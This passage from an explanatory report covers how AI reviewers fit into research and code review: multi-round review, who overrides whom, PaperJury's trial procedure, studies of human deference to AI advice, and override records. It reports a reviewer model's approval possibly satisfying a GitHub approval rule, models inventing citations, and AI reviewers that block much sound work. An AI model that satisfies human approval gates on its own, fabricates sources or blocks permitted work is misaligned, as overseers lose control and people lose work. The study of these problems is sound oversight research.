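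A second reviewer that saw nothing from the first round did even worse. Only 17 percent of the findings from the two reviews were new matches to planted errors, compared with 30 percent for a single review. This measure penalizes repeated findings, which are expected from a reviewer that hasn't seen the first list, but precision is still lower when repeats are excluded. Nobody revised the artifacts between rounds, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a second review catches errors introduced by a revision.

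Pan and colleagues found that a fresh judge was more reliable than one that had seen the history. Their results seem to conflict with Song's, perhaps because Song asked reviewers to find more errors, while Pan and colleagues asked for a score. A project can use both results by dividing the work much as ARIS does. The reviewer that wrote the list checks whether the executor has closed each item, and then a final fresh reviewer answers the question in the packet. The fresh reviewer can reopen the work only with a specific finding and evidence from the files, so that a vague new complaint doesn't start another round.

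If missing a flaw would have serious consequences, the project could require several approvals of the same version. Huang and Yang accept a proof only if it passes the verifier's check five times out of five. If a flawed proof had a 40 percent chance of passing each independent check, it would pass all five about 1 percent of the time. But if each check wrongly rejected 10 percent of sound proofs, only about 59 percent would pass all five, so the rule needs a verifier that rarely rejects sound proofs. It also can't catch an error that the verifier misses every time.

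A team can test the whole loop with planted errors, just as it tests a single review. It runs corrupted and clean artifacts through every round, then counts the repairs, the damage, the errors left in place and the new errors. Counting is fairly easy for the planted errors, because the team can compare the final version with the uncorrupted one.

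## Who has the last word when the reviewer objects

A reviewer may refuse to withdraw a finding even after the executor returns evidence against it, so a project has to decide in advance whose view prevails. The project can limit the reviewer to advising a person, let it stop the work until a person overrides it, or let it decide alone on steps where a mistake would do little harm.

### How much authority to give the reviewer

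In *Paper Pilot*, the reviewer only advises. The manuscript's owner controls eight gates, one of which is for disputes with the reviewer. At that gate, the owner accepts or overrides the reviewer's recommendations, and the work can't pass while a recommendation lacks support or the reviewer's standards seem to have drifted. The main argument for letting the owner decide is that a review is also a model's output, with its own biases and misplaced confidence. If the reviewer's approval were final, a weak claim could pass because a second model accepted it. A person can also answer for the paper afterwards. Kong and colleagues likewise conclude that researchers should stay responsible for judgment, interpretation and experimental design, while AI takes over the more mechanical work.

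There is no good evidence yet that the human gates work. In *Paper Pilot*'s first test, two commercial models were put under pressure to cite widely. They invented up to 25 percent of their citations without the system's drafting rules, and none when they followed them. The test supports the rules, but it didn't measure what a person at each gate would catch.

Anthropic takes a similar position in its guidance for code review. The model's findings neither approve nor block a change by themselves, and a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code, has to approve it. GitHub can count a bot's approving review toward the required number of approvals, so the reviewer model might be able to satisfy a rule that requires only one. Anthropic therefore tells teams to require a code owner's approval, make sure that every owner is a person, keep the owners' credentials away from agents,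 and cancel approvals when new commits arrive.

People can easily ignore advice, though. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 45 percent said they frequently saw AI comments that the code's author hadn't responded to, and 23 percent said they sometimes saw no reply where they thought one was needed.

If the reviewer can block work, the work stays on hold until somebody responds, whereas a busy team that ignores an advisory finding lets the flaw through. Holding the work is the better default if passing flawed work does much more harm than delaying sound work. Anthropic's guidance allows this, since an engineer can use the number of serious findings to hold up a change automatically.

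The power to block work is useful only to the extent that the reviewer can tell which problems are serious. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a report on the AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference, lists trouble judging the significance of problems as one of the reviews' weaknesses. A reviewer with this fault will block a lot of sound work, and people may start overriding it without reading its findings.

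The case for letting the reviewer decide alone starts with how expensive it is to keep people attentive. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, people need sharply higher pay to keep checking consistently as the AI becomes more reliable, because almost everything they check is correct. Someone who has to approve 50 harmless formatting changes may be less careful with the one change that matters.

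A project could let models handle routine cases and send only disputed ones to a person. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) suggests doing this with students' work, where several models would mark the answers first and people would look at those on which the models disagree most. Measuring the disagreement takes no extra work, but it won't reveal errors that all the models share. The AI reviewer should therefore have the last word only on steps that people can easily reverse, or where a later gate would catch the mistake.

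One project can use all three arrangements. In the translation project, the reviewer could decide alone whether the results table's formatting is acceptable, block the table until the project's owner overrides the reviewer, and advise the owner on whether the finished paper is worth submitting.

### How PaperJury settles a contested finding

*PaperJury* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks computer-science manuscripts before submission and has a procedure for disputed findings. Fixed code first divides the manuscript into passages, and the system makes a protected list of the manuscript's central claims. Each of three models then reads the whole manuscript and lists its weaknesses, linking each one to particular passages. In an example from *PaperJury*, one table presents a result as the best on a benchmark, but another table three pages later gives a higher number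 for a baseline.

The system merges the findings into a ledger that tracks each one from round to round. A fixed rule then sends minor and mechanical findings to a process that uses little compute, and major ones that are open to dispute to a "trial". In the trial, one model defends the paper using the whole manuscript. In the example, it might point out that the two tables use different test sets. A jury of models judges the finding from the relevant passages, with less exposure to the original reviewer's framing. If the jurors don't agree enough, a larger panel may take over. Code computes the verdict from the votes.

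The system drops each finding as invalid, marks it as valid and fixable, or returns it to the author because it needs something that software shouldn't supply, such as a new experiment. For a fixable finding, a model drafts an edit. Before applying it, the system checks that the edit stays within the intended passage, breaks no cross-references, leaves the central claims unchanged and still lets the document compile. The system records all edits so that it can undo them. The models then review the new version, and a fixed rule, based on the ledger and a limit of five rounds, determines when they stop.

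Wang and colleagues tested the system on 12 papers. Experts classified a sample of findings without seeing the system's verdicts. The table leaves out 16 findings that they could not classify.

| PaperJury's verdict | Findings classified | Experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop as invalid | 39 | 87% |
| Valid and fixable | 69 | 91% |
| Return to the author | 43 | 86% |

The trial seems worth running. On six of the papers, agreement with the experts fell from 88 to 73 percent when the researchers replaced the trial with a single judgment by a model. Removing the checks on edits raised the share of unsafe edits on the same six papers from 3 to 18 percent. Of the 161 edits that PaperJury applied, 4 were unsafe, compared with 19 of 172 in a system where a model judged the findings and decided when to stop.

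The dropped findings are the most worrying part of the results. The experts disagreed with 5 of the 39 drops, mostly because they thought the reviewer had found a real flaw that could be fixed. A project that uses this procedure should have a person read a sample of the dropped findings. The trial can't catch flaws that no reviewer raised, and PaperJury found only 64 percent of the major issues on the experts' lists. All 12 papers were about machine learning, computer vision or language processing, so the results may not carry over to other fields.

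PaperJury works from the manuscript, so it can't settle a dispute that depends on the logs, such as whether the reported 2.1 came from the best of five runs. A trial makes more sense for disputes about interpretation, such as whether a conclusion goes too far. If the parties agree on the facts but disagree about what the field expects, a specialist should decide.

### Agreement before and after seeing the AI's review

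Giving a person the last word adds little if the person accepts whatever the reviewer says. It is hard to tell whether this happened in *SAGE* (Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that scores grant applications against a funder's criteria and links its judgments to evidence in the application. The researchers compared the system's scores for 35 applications with two sets of human scores.

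The first set came from the original competition, before SAGE had reviewed anything. The second came from reviewers at the foundation, who read SAGE's drafts and then scored the same applications. The researchers measured agreement beyond chance with a weighted κ, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement was 0.29 for the experts who had not seen SAGE's output and 0.58 for those who had.

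The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first is for total scores and the second is for scores on single criteria. But agreement also rose on each of the eight criteria. For example, κ rose from 0.29 to 0.49 on the budget and from 0.02 to 0.55 on the applicant's organizational capacity.

Better judgment could explain the increase. An application includes a budget, letters and other attachments, and SAGE may have pointed the reviewers to evidence they would have overlooked. The second review was also organized by criterion, which may have made it more careful. The reviewers didn't accept everything in SAGE's drafts. A model compared 1,584 statements in the drafts with the reviewers' comments and found that the reviewers had confirmed 51 percent, disputed 19 percent and not mentioned the rest.

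Deference could produce the same increase. The second group of reviewers saw SAGE's assessment before giving their own, so they may have started from its score and changed it only when something looked clearly wrong. SAGE's scores were on average 0.57 points higher than the original experts' but only 0.24 higher than the second group's. The gap may have narrowed because SAGE's higher scores influenced the second group, or because that group found merits the first had missed.

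Exposure may also have affected SAGE's comparison with a simpler system, whose agreement with the second group was only κ = 0.33. Those reviewers had read SAGE's drafts but not the simpler system's, so any deference to what they had read would favor SAGE. Varapaev and colleagues acknowledge a possible exposure effect and call for a study that randomizes which reviewers get access.

To separate judgment from deference, such a study would need some AI reviews known to be wrong. Every reviewer would first score the work alone. A random half would then see the AI's review, while the other half took a second look without it, since people may improve just by looking again. Reviewers with better judgment would move toward the AI's view only when it was right, while those who deferred would also move toward it when it was wrong. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) shows that randomly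 choosing the cases in which people see a recommendation is enough to estimate how it changes their error rate, even where a human must make the final decision.

The correct answers must also come from people who haven't seen the AI's output, and they have to be accurate. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured how often 51 people accepted an AI's mistakes on medical images. The rate was 15.6 percent when judged against the original labels and 7.8 percent when judged against an independent standard, applied only to unambiguous images. Slightly more than half of the drop came from leaving out the ambiguous images and the rest from correcting the labels. In all the remaining cases, the AI had missed a real abnormality and the person accepted its answer. The equivalent at a gate is a person who accepts the AI reviewer's approval when it has missed a flaw.

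### When the AI is wrong

Baumann and colleagues say several questions still need user studies, including whether human reviewers catch an AI's errors or pass them on. The closest experiment from 2026 used teaching videos instead of papers. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts score 12 videos on ten qualities, first alone and then with an AI's scores and reasons in front of them. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

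The experts clearly disagreed with the AI on 44 percent of the planted errors and on 10 percent of its correct scores. They caught 55 percent of the errors that were off by four points but only 29 percent of those off by two. They revised only 21 percent of their own scores where the AI was wrong and 17 percent where it was right, so most kept their own opinion even when they hadn't objected to the AI's. That is reassuring about the scores, but at an approval step where a person only has to confirm the AI's decision, a mistake gets through if the person doesn't object.

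When the AI's scores were unaltered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, and they agreed more with one another. Some of the improvement may come from the answer key, because the researcher who settled the correct scores had read the AI's comments. Measured against the experts' own first scores, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. Nobody scored the videos a second time without the AI, so practice could also explain part of the improvement. The increase in agreement doesn't show that the AI made the experts more accurate, since people who all lean toward the same AI score will also agree more.

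Following the AI was sometimes right. One video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation, but the AI noticed the mistake. A person who never defers to the reviewer would miss mistakes like this one.

Radiologists did much worse in an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). The 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. The same paper cites another study in which wrong advice did as much harm when people believed it came from a human, so replacing the AI with a human adviser would not necessarily solve the problem.

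In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 early-stage innovations without AI, with only an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and a written explanation. The explanations increased people's reliance on the AI and may have led them to reject more of the promising but unconventional ideas. Because a reviewer's explanation may also make people defer more, the person at a gate should look at the evidence files and write down a provisional decision before reading the reviewer's argument.

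### Feedback on reviews at ICLR 2025

The largest experiment on AI in peer review instead tested AI advice to human reviewers about how they had written their reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, ran it at ICLR 2025, where reviewers submitted 44,831 reviews. For a random half of these, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It had no access to the reviewer's scores and didn't suggest new criticisms. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see its comments, and the reviewer was free to ignore them.

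Reviewers later updated 26.6 percent of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. This comparison is slightly biased in favor of the feedback, because the 26.6 percent figure leaves out 3,521 reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, mostly because they were already good. Even if reviewers had updated none of those, the rate for the whole selected group would be 22 percent, so the feedback clearly had an effect.

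Based on a model's comparison of the original and revised reviews, reviewers used about 12,222 of the suggestions, or nearly 18 percent. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of reviews without knowing which version was revised, and they preferred the revised one 89 percent of the time. The pairs came only from reviewers who had used most of the feedback they received.

The conference accepted 32.3 percent of the papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. One would expect about this result from advice on wording, and it doesn't show that people would be equally independent if an AI told them to reject a paper. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed and interviewed some of the reviewers, who welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions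 that challenged their authority to judge the paper.

AI may have more influence when it helps write the review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an analysis of ICLR 2024 in which papers with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than similar papers without one. Among borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points. The analysts had to infer which reviews had used AI, and AI use wasn't randomly assigned, so something else could explain the difference.

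### What an override record needs

A team that records every override can learn whether it trusts its reviewer too much or too little. For example, it would record that the project's owner approved the translation table after the reviewer blocked it because 14 test sentences also appear in the training data.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | F2, block: 14 sentences appear in both `train.txt` and `test.txt` |
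| Reason for the override | The matches are stock phrases, such as "Thank you very much", that most large collections of text contain |
| Evidence | A list of the 14 matches; without them, the mean gain is still 0.6 points |
| Person responsible | The owner's name and the date |
| Later outcome | Open; a rerun on a new test set will show whether the gain holds |

A reason for overriding the reviewer has to address the finding. "The reviewer is too strict" might be true, but nobody can check it against the files. The record should name a person who made the decision, and that person must not rely on the executor's word alone. *Paper Pilot* gives the decision to the manuscript's owner, who may badly want the paper finished, so for important claims a second person should have to agree.

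Teams are most likely to leave the later outcome out of their records. *Paper Pilot* logs the reviewer's output and the owner's decision. Its evidence record has fields for the evidence, the approver's role and any accepted risk, but none for what happened afterwards. Anthropic's guidance treats the history of a code change as the record and recommends comparing the defects a team catches before merging with those that reach users. A research team could similarly compare the problems it catches in review with those that emerge later through failed replications, corrections and audits.

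The share of blocks that a team overrides is hard to interpret by itself. A team that overrides 40 of 100 blocks may have an overly strict reviewer or be careless, and a team that overrides none may have an excellent reviewer or may never question it. To find out which is true of the first team, someone who doesn't know which blocks were overridden could examine 20 of the 40 overridden artifacts and 20 of the 60 that stayed blocked.

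| | Flawed, of 20 overridden | Flawed, of 20 still blocked | Estimated share of all blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 2 | 6 | 22% |
| Team B | 9 | 18 | 72% |

Team A's reviewer blocks too much. The team was usually right to override it, but the team also left 14 of the 20 other artifacts blocked for no good reason, so it probably defers too often. Team B's reviewer is usually right, and nearly half of the team's overrides released flawed work.

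Without the second sample, Team A would never discover its mistaken blocks, because blocked work goes no further and produces no outcome. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* calls this the selective labels problem. Samples of 20 also leave a lot of uncertainty, since finding two flawed artifacts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 30 percent.

The acceptable rate of flawed overrides depends on how serious a mistake would be. Team A's rate of 10 percent would exceed the 5 percent threshold for the published safety claim, but Team B's 45 percent would be within the 75 percent threshold for the $50 pilot.

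It helps to sort the override records by type of finding and by person. If overriding complaints about missing baselines nearly always turns out to be right, the team should change the reviewer's instructions on baselines. If most of the flawed work got through on one person's overrides, and those records cite no evidence, the team should require a second signature on that person's overrides.
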